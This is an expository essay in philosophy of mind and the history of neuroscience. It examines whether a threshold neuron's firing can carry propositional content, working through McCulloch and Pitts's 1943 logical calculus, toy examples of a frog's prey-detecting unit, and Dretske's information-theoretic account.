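# Whether a Single Threshold Neuron Can Represent a Proposition

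## Threshold neurons, propositions and intentional content

A threshold neuron is a simplified model of a nerve cell. It has several inputs and one output, each either on or off at any moment, and the output comes on (the neuron "fires") when enough of the inputs are on. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts introduced the model in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They concluded from its mathematics that the activity of a single neuron is "inherently propositional", and that every mental event is therefore about something.

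Whether a single threshold neuron can represent a proposition depends on what the neuron does, what a proposition is, and what it would take for a brief event in one cell to have a proposition as its content. It also depends on how the claim is understood, since people who accept it may mean something almost trivial or something very bold.

### What a threshold unit computes

Write x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ for the inputs, each equal to 1 when active and 0 when not. Each input has a weight, w, which is a fixed number. The unit fires if and only if

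w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

where θ (theta) is the threshold. *Lattice induced threshold functions and Boolean functions* (2013) gives this as the classical definition. An input with a positive weight pushes the unit towards firing, and an input with a negative weight pushes it away. The 1943 version treated inhibition more harshly, since a single active inhibitory input blocked firing outright, but nothing in what follows turns on the difference. How far real neurons behave like the formula is an empirical matter, and one can define the unit without settling it.

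In a toy example, a froglike animal has three detectors in its visual system. One is active when something small is in view, another when something dark is in view, and the third when something moving is in view. All three feed a single threshold unit, the prey unit, each with weight 1. When the prey unit fires, the animal's tongue snaps out. Three yes/no inputs allow eight patterns, and the threshold determines which of them make the unit fire.

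| Small | Dark | Moving | Sum | θ = 3 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | silent | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | silent |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | fires | fires |

A unit's firing condition is the set of patterns on which it fires. The prey unit's firing condition has one member at θ = 3 and four at θ = 2. At θ = 3, the unit misses a pale fly and a dark fly that sits still. At θ = 2, the tongue goes out for both flies, but also for a small dark pebble and a big dark leaf moving in the wind. Changing the weights can also change the firing condition. If the weight on "moving" is 2 and θ is 3, the unit fires only when something moves and is also small or dark, which covers three patterns. Doubling every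 weight and the threshold together leaves the firing condition unchanged, so many different settings share one firing condition, and the formula has no term for flies in any of these settings.

Some firing conditions are impossible for a single unit. For example, no choice of weights and threshold makes a unit fire only when exactly one of "small" and "dark" is active. The unit fires on "small" alone only if w₁ ≥ θ, and on "dark" alone only if w₂ ≥ θ. It stays silent when neither is active only if θ > 0. Together, these conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so the unit also fires when both are active.

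The same point can be shown geometrically, with the four patterns of two inputs as the corners of a square. A threshold unit draws a straight line and fires for the corners on one side of it. The two corners for "exactly one" are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. With three inputs, the patterns are the corners of a cube and the line becomes a plane; with more inputs, it becomes a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent. A condition is linearly separable if such a boundary can separate the patterns that satisfy it from those that do not. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) states the general result that a unit can compute a condition if and only if the condition is linearly separable.

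*What Perceptrons Can Compute*, a chapter from a university course (a perceptron is a threshold unit that learns its weights), lists all sixteen possible functions of two inputs. Fourteen are separable, and the exceptions are "exactly one" and its opposite, "both or neither". The separable share falls to 104 of 256 functions for three inputs, 1,882 of 65,536 for four, and about 0.002% for five, though the absolute number still grows fast. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, shows that picking out one separable function of n inputs takes n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, with an error that vanishes as n grows. That is roughly 9,500 bits for a hundred inputs. This figure measures how many different conditions the unit could be set up to compute, not how much a given firing conveys, since the unit still either fires or doesn't.

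For some propositions about a unit's own inputs, no single unit can be made to fire exactly when the proposition is true. One example is "exactly one of the two inputs is active". A network of three units can compute this one. The first unit fires when at least one input is active, the second fires when both are, and the third, with a threshold of 1, gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1.

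### What a proposition is

A proposition is something that is true or false. Sentences are true or false too, but philosophers who believe in propositions think a sentence gets its truth or falsity from the proposition it expresses. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" and the English sentence "Snow is white" express the same proposition, and on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), each is true because that proposition is true. Propositions are also what people believe, doubt and know. Two people with no language in common can both believe that the earth is round.

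The truth condition of a sentence, or of anything else that can be true, is how the world must be for it to be true. "There is a fly here now" is true on a particular occasion if and only if a fly is at that place at that time. The sentence expresses different propositions at noon and at midnight, and one may be true and the other false. The words also need not express every part of the proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Crimmins holds that "It's raining" expresses a proposition about a particular place, although no word in the sentence contributes the place.

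Philosophers disagree much more about what propositions are, and two views dominate. The first is that a proposition is a structure with parts. The proposition that Jason loves Patty has parts corresponding to Jason, loving and Patty, and their arrangement distinguishes it from the proposition that Patty loves Jason. Theorists who hold this view disagree about what the parts are. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a standard version in which they are concepts. Others hold that Jason himself is part of the proposition. Crawford (2005) surveys both options in *Propositions*, associating the first with Gottlob Frege and the second with Bertrand Russell. Defenders of the structured view need to explain what holds the parts together, because a mere list of Jason, loving and Patty is neither true nor false.

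On the other view, a proposition is the set of possible situations, or "possible worlds", in which it is true. The proposition that there is a fly here now is the set of situations with a fly here now. This view doesn't have to explain what holds the parts of a proposition together, and it suits things like maps, which can be accurate or inaccurate without having anything like grammar. But it treats propositions that seem plainly different as the same. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true in every possible situation, so on this view they are the same proposition. Worse, the view implies that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number.

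Whether propositions are sets of situations or structures with parts matters for threshold units. A unit's firing condition picks out the input patterns that make it fire, and these look much like a set of situations. A single firing has no apparent parts for "fly" and "here". Someone who thinks of propositions as sets will therefore find it easier to credit a unit with one. But the members of a firing condition are input patterns, whereas a proposition about a fly concerns what is in front of the animal.

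### Intentionality, content and attitude

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The word can mislead newcomers, because beliefs, hopes and hatreds have this property as much as intentions do. The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern discussion in 1874 and held that all mental phenomena have it and nothing else does. McCulloch and Pitts used "intentional" in this sense.

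Intentionality is puzzling because it does not behave like ordinary relations between things. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both must exist. But a person can admire Sherlock Holmes, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, even though he does not exist. The connection between a thought and its object therefore cannot always be a causal link from the object to the thinker's brain.

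The content of a state is what it represents. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, distinguishes propositional content, such as that a cab is approaching, from the content of a concept, such as *dog*, which can form part of a proposition without being one. The prey unit's firing can be true or false if it means *that there is a fly here now*, but not if it means only *fly*, just as the word "fly" is not true or false by itself. Some contents work like commands, such as "snap now", which cannot be false even if it is a bad order.

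Content needs a carrier, which philosophers call its vehicle. The ink on a page is a vehicle, and what the sentence says is its content. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. The machine's physical states cause one another, and an interpretation maps those states to numbers. The states that stand for 2 and 3 together cause the state that stands for 5. In the prey unit, the vehicle is the spike, the electrical pulse that travels down the cell's output fibre. A spike is not small, dark or fly-shaped, and a spike just like it in another cell might have to do with sound. So inspecting the pulse alone will not reveal what it represents, if it represents anything.

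Finally, a propositional attitude, such as belief or desire, is a stance towards a proposition. Someone can believe that it is hot outside, want it to be hot outside, or suppose for the sake of argument that it is. These three attitudes to the same proposition have very different effects on what the person does. Attitudes can come in degrees. For example, someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today treats rain as having a one in four chance. A person can also have an attitude without using it, as when someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

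Chalmers insists on distinguishing concepts, propositions and attitudes. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system might represent killing humans or not killing them. Even once the proposition is known, the system might believe it or aim to make it true. Similarly, the prey unit's active detectors for small, dark and moving do not by themselves represent the proposition that one thing is all three. A small pebble, a dark rock and a waving pale reed in view together would also activate all three detectors.

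### Four claims that are easy to run together

With these terms in place, "the firing of a threshold unit is propositional" comes apart into at least four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A true sentence describes the firing.
2. The firing carries information about the world.
3. The firing represents the world as being a certain way, and can be wrong.
4. The unit, or the animal that owns it, believes something.

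The description claim is easy to satisfy, since at θ = 2 the prey unit does fire if and only if at least two of its three detectors are active. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) expresses the general rule, in its 1943 form, in logic. It pairs each unit and each moment with the proposition that the unit fires at that moment. That proposition is true if and only if, one step earlier, at least θ of the propositions about the unit's excitatory inputs were true and none of those about its inhibitory inputs was. The paper adds that an analyst assigns this semantics, and that being describable in logic does not settle what the animal represents. A mousetrap can be described in the same way. It snaps if and only if the load on its plate reaches a certain value, which is true whether or not the trap represents anything.

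Information relates a neuron's firing to the world beyond its inputs. In Martínez's definition, one thing indicates another if the second is more probable given the first than otherwise. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fly is within reach 2% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the prey unit fires. The firing then carries information about flies, even when no fly is there, because the 40% describes all the firings together. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same way, although nothing in the tree reads them.

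Claiming that the firing represents something adds a standard that the firing can fail to meet. Anyone who makes this claim must be able to call the firing false in at least some cases, and which cases depends on the content. When a small dark pellet rolls past and the prey unit fires, the firing is false if it means that there is a fly, but true if it means that there is something small, dark and moving. Egan reports that theorists have proposed both contents for the frog, as well as "frog food". According to her, a theory that cannot specify which content a state has cannot specify when the state is in error either.

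A belief requires a content, an attitude toward that content, and someone or something that has the attitude. "The frog believes there is a fly" could therefore be true while "the unit believes there is a fly" was false. One can also accept that a system represents something without accepting that it has beliefs. Chalmers thinks it plausible that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, but allows that it may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense.

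"Stronger" here means that each claim involves a heavier commitment, but the list is not a chain of strict implications. For example, some people have false beliefs that represent tree spirits. These beliefs cannot carry information about tree spirits in the sense just given, because there are none and nothing in a believer's head makes their presence more likely.

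## McCulloch and Pitts's claim that neural activity is propositional

McCulloch and Pitts proved that logic can describe networks of idealized neurons, and concluded that what happens in those neurons is about something. The proofs concern description: for each neuron there is a true sentence about when it fires. The conclusion concerns representation, and the paper offers surprisingly little to connect the two. With its steps separated, the argument runs roughly like this:

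1. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so for each neuron and each moment there is a proposition that is true if it fires and false if it doesn't.
2. The effects of neurons on one another match the logical relations among these propositions.
3. So a neuron's activity is itself propositional.
4. Nothing mental is smaller than the activity of a single neuron.
5. So every mental event is about something.

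Nearly all of the mathematics goes into establishing the match between neural effects and logical relations.

### From nets to formulas

McCulloch and Pitts make five assumptions. First, a neuron's activity is all-or-none. Second, a fixed number of its synapses (the junctions where other neurons act on it) must be active within a brief window for it to fire, and this number does not depend on the neuron's earlier activity or the synapses' positions on it. Third, the only significant delay is at the synapse. Fourth, an active inhibitory synapse blocks firing completely. Fifth, the structure of the net never changes.

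Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, a philosophical history of the 1943 paper, points out that the assumption about delay divides time into equal steps, with the events of one step affecting only the next. Other mathematical biologists of the period, including Pitts before he met McCulloch, described nervous activity with continuous quantities. If time is divided into steps and activity is all-or-none, logic can replace differential equations.

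McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons violate some of these assumptions. A neuron's threshold shifts after it fires, and learning changes connections. They responded by proving that nets with these features are equivalent to nets without them. For example, a net whose synapses change with experience has a counterpart with fixed synapses and added loops that gives the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. They also warned that neither of them "conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", since learning in a real brain is a lasting physical change even if an equivalent net has fixed synapses. They did not add a similar warning when they discussed the content of neural activity.

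Their notation is simple at its core. Number the neurons, and count time in synaptic delays. Nᵢ(t) is then the statement that neuron i fires at time t. To find when that statement is true, list every set of excitatory neurons whose synapses on neuron i are together enough to fire it, and call these the sufficient sets. Theorem I rests on the following rule:

Neuron i fires at time t, written Nᵢ(t), if and only if, at t − 1, every neuron in at least one sufficient set fired and no neuron that inhibits i fired.

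In the 1943 wording, the number of active synapses must exceed the threshold, while in the usual modern definition it must at least reach it. Because this number is always whole, the two definitions differ only by one in the value of the threshold.

Take the prey unit in the version where two active detectors are enough, and add a fourth detector, for something large overhead, which inhibits it. The sufficient sets are the three pairs of detectors, plus all three together, which adds nothing new. Writing P for the prey unit and S, D, M and L for the detectors of small, dark, moving and large, the rule gives:

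P(t) if and only if [S(t − 1) and D(t − 1)] or [S(t − 1) and M(t − 1)] or [D(t − 1) and M(t − 1)], and not L(t − 1).

Anyone with the wiring diagram can write this down mechanically. If other neurons feed the detector for "small", the same rule gives a formula for S, which can replace S(t − 1) once its times are moved back one step. In a net without loops, repeating this substitution eventually leaves only neurons that receive nothing from other neurons. McCulloch and Pitts call these neurons peripheral afferents, and they serve as sense receptors. Theorem I states that every neuron in a net without loops has a formula in terms of the peripheral afferents alone.

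### From formulas to nets

Conversely, Theorem II shows how to build a net for a given formula. The construction uses four operations: delay, "or", "and", and "and not". Suppose, as in Piccinini's diagrams, that every neuron needs two active excitatory synapses and no active inhibitory one to fire. An "or" neuron then gets two excitatory synapses from each of its inputs, so either input can fire it. An "and" neuron gets one from each. An "and not" neuron gets two from one input and an inhibitory synapse from the other. A delay neuron gets two from a single input and fires one step after it. Nets of these neurons can realize any formula built from the four operations, if extra steps of delay are acceptable.

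Nets can therefore meet conditions that no single unit can, such as "exactly one of the two inputs is active". McCulloch and Pitts conclude more generally that for any description of which neurons are firing and which are silent, except the description that all are silent, one can construct a net whose final neuron fires if and only if the description holds. That neuron's firing condition depends on the whole net leading up to it.

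Theorem III describes the exception. A neuron in these nets fires only if something excites it, so a formula has a net if and only if it is false whenever all the elementary statements in it are false. "M and not S" meets this condition, because activity in the motion detector supplies the excitation. "Not M" by itself fails it, so no neuron in the froglike animal could fire exactly when nothing is moving. "If S then D" fails because a conditional of this kind counts as true when both its parts are false. "Both or neither" also fails, however many neurons one adds. Exactly half of all truth functions meet the condition, which for two inputs means eight of the sixteen.

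The restriction comes more from the model than from logic. McCulloch and Pitts note in a later paper, *The Statistical Organization of Nervous Activity*, that the restriction disappears if some neurons fire spontaneously. A neuron that fires at every step can excite an "and not" neuron that the motion detector inhibits. The "and not" neuron then fires whenever the motion detector was silent one step earlier, which realizes "not M".

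A neuron that excites itself through a loop keeps firing once an input has set it off, so its firing at t corresponds to the statement that the input was active at some earlier time. The formula now includes "there is a past time such that", without specifying which time. "Or" has a similar effect without a loop, since the firing of the prey unit doesn't settle which two detectors were active. McCulloch and Pitts drew the broad conclusion from this that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time". They regarded this ignorance as inseparable from the abstraction that makes knowledge useful.

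### The heat illusion

The paper applies the method to one perceptual effect. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold. McCulloch and Pitts let neuron 1 be a heat receptor and neuron 2 a cold receptor, and let neurons 3 and 4 be ones whose activity "implies a sensation of heat and cold". They require that:

N₃(t) if and only if N₁(t − 1), or N₂(t − 3) and not N₂(t − 2)

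N₄(t) if and only if N₂(t − 2) and N₂(t − 1)

To build the net, they let neuron 2 excite a relay neuron, which fires one step later. Neuron 4 is an "and" neuron with inputs from the relay and neuron 2, so it fires when the cold receptor has been active for two steps running. An "and not" neuron takes the same two inputs, with neuron 2 as the inhibitor, so it fires when the cold receptor was active and has just stopped. Neuron 3 is an "or" neuron with inputs from this "and not" neuron and from the heat receptor.

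Working through the formulas for cold of different lengths, with no heat present, gives these times:

| Cold receptor fires at | Neuron 4 ("cold") fires at | Neuron 3 ("heat") fires at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 5 |

The top row shows the illusion. The other rows show a slip in the formula, which also produces a burst of "heat" when any longer period of cold ends, although the longer touch is supposed to feel only cold. Adding "and not N₂(t − 4)" to the cold part of the formula for N₃ fixes this by requiring that the receptor fired for a single step. The repaired formula also passes the test of Theorem III, so the slip does not undermine the method.

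Where the illusion arises matters more for the question of content. When a cold object touches the skin briefly, neuron 3 fires because the cold receptor was active and then stopped. The formula for neuron 3 allows for this case and is true of it. The firing is an error only if it means that something hot is touching the skin. That meaning comes from the English phrase that introduces neurons 3 and 4, not from any theorem. Someone could relabel neuron 3 as the neuron for tickling without changing any formula or synapse.

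McCulloch and Pitts observe that the illusion shows how much the correspondence between perception and the external world depends on the structure of the net between them. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with deriving aboutness from the all-or-none law, since neurons 3 and 4 both obey that law.

### Psychons

McCulloch's history helps explain why the step to content seemed natural to him. In a later lecture, *What Is a Number, That a Man May Know It*, he recalls that in 1923 he gave up trying to build a logic of transitive verbs and tried instead to invent "a kind of least psychic event", which he named the psychon. A psychon had to meet four requirements. First, it either happened or didn't. Second, it happened only if its cause had happened, and in that sense it implied its cause. Third, it proposed to later psychons that its cause had happened. Fourth, psychons had to combine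 into the equivalents of more complicated propositions about their causes. In 1929 it struck him that the impulses of neurons might be events of this kind, and that they might combine where several neurons converge on another.

Piccinini warns that the only known evidence for this early project is what McCulloch wrote about it decades later. Jerome Lettvin, a close friend of Pitts, thought that McCulloch hadn't applied Boolean logic to the brain until he worked with Pitts. Piccinini finds that hard to believe, given how consistently McCulloch described his early interest. The historian Lily Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, traces the psychon back to the monads of the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, which were indivisible units of perception.

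On McCulloch's account, psychons had content by definition, before he connected them to neurons. A nerve impulse clearly meets two of his requirements for a psychon, since it either happens or doesn't and, in normal conditions, depends on a cause. When he identified impulses with psychons, he also credited impulses with the remaining properties, including content.

Letters that Piccinini found in McCulloch's papers show how McCulloch argued that neural activity is propositional. In June 1942, McCulloch wrote to Frank Fremont-Smith, the medical director of a foundation that later sponsored conferences on cybernetics. He reasoned that a stimulus only triggers an impulse, while the cell's own metabolism powers it. From this he inferred that neural reactions bear to their causes "the same relation that propositions do to that which they propose".

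There is some reason to treat the impulse as two-valued. A neuron supplies the energy for its own impulse, so a stronger stimulus doesn't make a bigger one, and the next cell receives only the fact that an impulse occurred and when. But a mousetrap's spring also supplies the energy for its snap, so this feature doesn't by itself show that an impulse represents a proposition.

Around February 1943, McCulloch wrote to the physiologist Ralph Lillie that neural activity is related to the world outside the organism as a proposition is related to what it proposes. He explained that the all-or-none behaviour of neurons corresponds one-to-one to psychons, which have "the property of reference characteristic of propositions". This doesn't work as an argument, because things that correspond one-to-one need not share properties. The seats in a full theatre correspond one-to-one to the audience, but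 they don't have the audience's beliefs. To show that impulses refer to anything, McCulloch would have needed a reason that didn't already treat them as psychons.

McCulloch was open about how much he hoped to get from the formal match between neural activity and propositional logic. In May 1943 he told a meeting of psychiatrists that systems like the nervous system "necessarily show those aspects of behavior that make us call it 'mental'". Piccinini comments that this inference from formal properties to mental ones will strike most readers as fallacious.

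### Content assumed, not derived

According to Piccinini, McCulloch and Pitts based their 1943 theory on simplifying neurons until inferences between propositions could be mapped onto neural events, and on assuming that each neural pulse has a propositional content. They seem to have thought that the simplification justified the assumption, which he calls "dubious at best".

McCulloch and Pitts introduce the idea of content by reporting that one of them, McCulloch, had come "by considerations impertinent to this argument" to regard a neuron's response as equivalent to a proposition that proposed its adequate stimulus, the stimulus sufficient to excite it. They never give the considerations. Piccinini dates the explicit discussion of mental content in this literature to the late 1960s, so McCulloch wasn't evading a well-known problem.

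The step is easy to miss because McCulloch and Pitts's wording is ambiguous. They write that the activity of any neuron "may be represented as a proposition". This is true if it means that Nᵢ(t) represents the activity, as a timetable represents trains. But for the activity to be intentional, it must itself represent something in the world. Piccinini concludes from the wording and the background that McCulloch and Pitts meant both.

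Even with the direction reversed, the calculus supplies the wrong content. Nᵢ(t) concerns the neuron itself. The later paper on statistical organization is explicit about this: for a neuron A and a time t, McCulloch and Pitts say that the corresponding proposition asserts "that there is a signal on A". Compare three candidates for what the prey unit's firing could mean:

- The prey unit is firing.
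- One step ago, at least two of the detectors for small, dark and moving were active, and the detector for something large was not.
- There is a fly here now.

The rule behind Theorem I connects the unit's firing to the earlier state of its detectors. The theory doesn't connect the firing to the fly, because the substitutions stop at the peripheral afferents. Piccinini takes the "adequate stimulus" in the 1943 text to be a certain input to the neuron at a certain time. On that reading, the content would be about the detectors. But the letter to Lillie shows that McCulloch wanted a relation to the world outside the organism.

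A further defect is that neither of the two contents the calculus does supply can be false when the unit fires. One is that the unit is firing, which is true whenever it fires. The other is that its inputs were sufficient, which is true because nothing else makes it fire in the idealized net. McCulloch told Lillie, in a passage that Piccinini quotes, that he and Pitts had deliberately left malfunctions out. Irregularities, he wrote, "lead rather to a theory of error than a theory of knowledge". Leaving them out is a reasonable way to simplify a model of neural circuits, but it leaves the theory with no false firings, and a state that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it.

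According to McCulloch and Pitts, each reaction of a neuron has "a corresponding assertion of a simple proposition". On this account, a neuron cannot assert something false, because its firing both makes the assertion and makes it true. Nᵢ(t) is false whenever neuron i is silent, but a silent neuron hasn't asserted anything, so this is not a false assertion like that of a person who announces a fly when there is none.

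McCulloch wanted neural signals to be capable of falsehood. *Machines That Think and Want* compares a neuron to a telegraph relay. The neuron can signal to the next one only that something tripped it. McCulloch calls this signal an "atomic proposition", the smallest event that can be true or false. He adds that the signal is false if something evokes it unnaturally, as when someone presses on an eyeball and sees light.

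These remarks conflict. Pressing the eyeball does trip the neuron, so if the signal means only that something tripped it, the signal is true. It can be false only if it means something more, such as that there is light. The word "unnaturally" also implies a standard for what ought to trip the neuron, but the all-or-none law contains no such standard. Later philosophers tried to supply one, often discussing the frogs whose vision McCulloch's collaborators studied in 1959.

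### Light switches

Suppose a lamp has two switches in series. Let A(t) and B(t) be the statements that the first and second switches are closed at time t, and let L(t) be the statement that the lamp is on at t. Then L(t) is true if and only if A(t) and B(t) are both true. On a staircase with a switch at each end, the lamp typically lights when exactly one switch is up. The lamp is either on or off, the mains supply its energy while the switches only let the current through, and logic describes the whole arrangement. Kay mentions that Claude Shannon's 1937 thesis applied Boolean algebra to relays and switching circuits, six years before McCulloch and Pitts applied logic to nerve nets.

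If two-valued activity and logical relations were enough to make neural activity propositional, they would also make the staircase lamp's activity propositional, and the lamp would be about something. One could accept that result, but then the claim that neural activity is propositional would not explain anything about minds in particular, and the theory was meant to explain the mind.

A better reply is that neurons, unlike the lamp's switches, connect to eyes, skin and muscles. This difference is real and may well be what matters. But the reply gives up the original argument, because the connections would then account for the content. The same difficulty arises today for anyone who assigns propositions to units in an artificial network because the units' activity matches a formula.

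The argument also ends with a gap between neurons and minds. McCulloch and Pitts claim that a psychon "can be no less than the activity of a single neuron". This sets a minimum size but leaves open whether the smallest mental event takes one neuron or ten thousand. If it takes ten thousand, a single firing may have no mental character at all. Even if each firing had a content, it would not follow that a whole mental event has one. The contents would have to combine, which was McCulloch's fourth requirement on psychons. The theorems show that firing conditions combine, but one can extend this to contents only if each firing already has a content.

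### Whether the net performs inferences

Piccinini reports that the logician Frederic Fitch, reviewing the paper for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, pointed out that despite its title it doesn't contain a logical calculus in the logician's sense. A calculus needs a grammar, which determines which expressions are well formed, and a deductive system, which determines what can be derived from what. McCulloch and Pitts provided a grammar, but instead of a deductive system they gave assumptions about neurons and methods for getting from a net to its formulas and back.

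This point about the title bears on the claim that neural activity is propositional. In a letter to Fremont-Smith that Piccinini quotes, McCulloch compares the relation between a neuron's incoming and outgoing impulses to that between "logical antecedents" and "logical consequences". In a deductive system, "S and D" follows from S together with D whatever the world is like, but in a net the output neuron fires after its inputs because of its synapses. If someone cuts one of them, the inputs can fire without the output. The formula "P(t) if and only if S(t − 1) and D(t − 1)" therefore describes a local causal regularity, and the person using it, rather than the net, does the deducing.

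McCulloch listed a related mistake, confusing material with strict implication, among his difficulties of the 1930s. "If p then q" holds as a material implication unless p is true and q is false. Strict implication requires that p could not be true while q was false. An impulse implies its cause in a weaker sense than strict implication, much as smoke implies fire, and we can learn about a fire from its smoke without the smoke asserting anything.

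Still, physical causation can carry out an inference. An adding machine adds even though it works by gears, and a neural net might perform inferences in the same way. But we can say which inference a net performs only after settling what its states stand for, and a single neuron with two inputs shows how much the answer depends on that.

### AND or OR

McCulloch and Pitts give the example of a neuron D that fires only if neurons A and C both fired one step before. They describe it with "and", saying that D has a signal at t + 1 if and only if A and C had signals at t. This description counts firing as true and silence as false. That choice is natural given what their propositions mean, but one could equally use propositions that are true when the neurons are silent.

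| A | C | D, one step later | If firing is true | If silence is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fires | fires | fires | T, T → T | F, F → F |
| fires | silent | silent | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| silent | fires | silent | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| silent | silent | silent | F, F → F | T, T → T |

In the column where firing is true, D is true only when both inputs are true, which is AND. In the column where silence is true, D is true when at least one input is true, which is OR. In each row, the columns describe the same cell in the same physical condition. Mixed labellings give other functions. If firing counts as true for the inputs and silence counts as true for the output, D computes "not both". With those labels reversed, it computes "neither".

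The philosophers Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak have used cases of this kind to argue that a device's physics is compatible with several functions, and that what its states represent helps determine which one it computes. Piccinini has defended the opposite position in other work, holding that computation can be individuated without content, by how a mechanism processes its inputs and how it functions within the larger system it belongs to. On this view, neuron D is the computing component it is because it fires when, and only when, both inputs fire. "AND" and "OR" are then two names for the same behaviour, which can be identified without knowing what the signals represent.

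The dispute is unresolved, but McCulloch and Pitts's inference fails whichever side is right. If Shagrir and Sprevak are right, the neuron's signals must have content before it can be said to compute AND, so computing AND can't be what gives them content. If Piccinini is right, the neuron can compute whether or not its signals have content, so its computing doesn't show that they do. Content would have to come from something other than the logic. The heat example contains a candidate, which McCulloch and Pitts mention only as a known fact of physiology, that heat and cold affect different receptors in the skin.

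## What a neuron's firing indicates about the world

A heat receptor in the skin responds to heat, so one might say its activity means heat, much as smoke means fire. The philosopher Paul Grice called this natural meaning and contrasted it with the non-natural meaning of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difference with measles. If Colleen's spots naturally mean measles, then she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not she does.

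Grice explained non-natural meaning in terms of a speaker's intention to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. This can't explain the content of neural activity, because intentions already have content. Natural meaning doesn't presuppose minds, so it is a promising start for a theory on which a neuron's firing means whatever it reliably indicates. But a signal can naturally mean only what is true, so the theory must still explain how a belief can be false.

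### Dretske's definition

Fred Dretske developed the most influential theory of this kind in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the central definition as follows:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

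Here s is some thing, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol given the reading is 1. k matters because the same signal can be more informative to someone who knows more. If a chess player learns that a knight did not move to one square, and already knows that other pieces block all but one of its remaining moves, the signal also carries the information about where the knight went.

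The probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence, not a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature in the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be equally warm, because its reading doesn't depend on the temperature there. Dretske also applies the definition to nerve cells, saying that the discharge of a light receptor in the eye carries the information that a photon has arrived.

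Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a signal to make something exactly 1 probable in order to carry the information that it is so. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal that made F and G each 0.91 probable would carry both pieces of information, but it might not carry the information that s is both F and G, since the probability of both could be as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost along a chain of signals even though every link passed it on. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may leave A below 0.9. This violates what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a perfect copy of a copy preserves the information in the original. Third, information should be able to support knowledge. Someone who draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and no particular number of red balls short of 100 would obviously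 change that.

### Flies at two thresholds

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fly is within reach in 10% of moments. At θ = 3, the prey unit fires in 90% of the moments with a fly and 5% of the others. At θ = 2, it fires in 99% of the moments with a fly and 30% of the others. Over 1,000 moments, this gives:

| | θ = 3 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firings with a fly present | 90 | 99 |
| Firings with no fly present | 45 | 270 |
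| All firings | 135 | 369 |
| Share of firings with a fly present | 67% | 27% |
| Share of silent moments with a fly present | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The lower threshold misses almost no flies, but most of its firings occur without one. Bayes' theorem gives the same result directly. At θ = 3, the probability of a fly given a firing is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.67.

If one thing indicates another whenever it makes the other more probable, then the neuron's firing indicates a fly at both thresholds, since it raises the probability of a fly from 10% to 67% at one and 27% at the other. By Dretske's definition, firing at either threshold does not carry the information that a fly is present. Even the 90 firings at θ = 3 that occur with a fly present do not carry it. Dretske gives the example of seeing Jimmy come through the door when it could have been his twin brother Johnny. Even if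 Johnny rarely comes home so early, what one sees does not carry the information that it is Jimmy.

Adjusting the threshold can't ensure that the unit fires only for flies, because a pellet that activates all three detectors will set it off at any threshold that lets a fly do so. The share of firings that occur with a fly depends on the surroundings as well as the unit. If flies were present half the time, 95% of the firings at θ = 3 would occur with a fly, but if they were present 1% of the time, only 15% would. In a pond where only flies could set the unit off, the figure would be 100%, and the same unit, with the same weights and threshold, would meet Dretske's condition.

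Dretske anticipated the complaint that probabilities of 1 hardly ever occur. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with its leads, but we treat the condition of the spring and leads as fixed when we read the voltage from the needle. Dretske calls such fixed circumstances channel conditions. A defender of the prey unit could try to treat the absence of pellets as a channel condition. That would be hard to justify when a third of the firings occur without a fly, though Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed has a "certain arbitrary or pragmatic element".

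When an idealized unit with threshold θ = 2 fires, the probability that at least two of its detectors were active is 1. The strict definition therefore gives the firing the same content as McCulloch and Pitts's calculus does. That content is about the detectors, and it cannot be false when the unit fires.

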